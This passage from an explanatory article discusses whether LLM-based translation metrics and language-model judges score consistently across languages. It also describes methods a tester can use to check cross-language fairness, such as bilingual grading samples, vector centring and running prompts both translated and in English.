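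Detailed grading rules do not necessarily solve the problem either. *XQ-MEval*, the translation dataset with equal numbers of errors in each language, tests two metrics built on language models. ReMedy is a language model trained to score translations, while GEMBA-MQM prompts a language model to mark errors as a human MQM annotator would. Both gave substantially different scores to Chinese, Spanish and Japanese translations with the same number of errors. Fixed deductions make scores comparable only if the model finds errors equally well in every language and rates their severity the same way.

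### Whether a cross-language check is still necessary

None of the three alternatives removes the need for a cross-language check. Translation comes closest, because it removes the embedding model's differences between languages from the score. But the translator has to preserve good and bad answers equally well in every language. A tester can check this by having bilingual teachers grade a sample of original answers and comparing their grades with the scores of the translations. The sample should include English answers that have been translated into another language and back.

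After centring the vectors or removing directions from them, the tester needs to compare scores at higher levels of quality as well as at the floor, because centring makes the floors nearly equal by design.

A test of a language-model judge needs both strong and weak answers. Running it once with translated instructions and once with the same English instructions for every language would show how much of any shift in scores comes from the prompt. Each new judge needs its own test, because the size of the shift varied considerably between the models that Zhou and colleagues examined.
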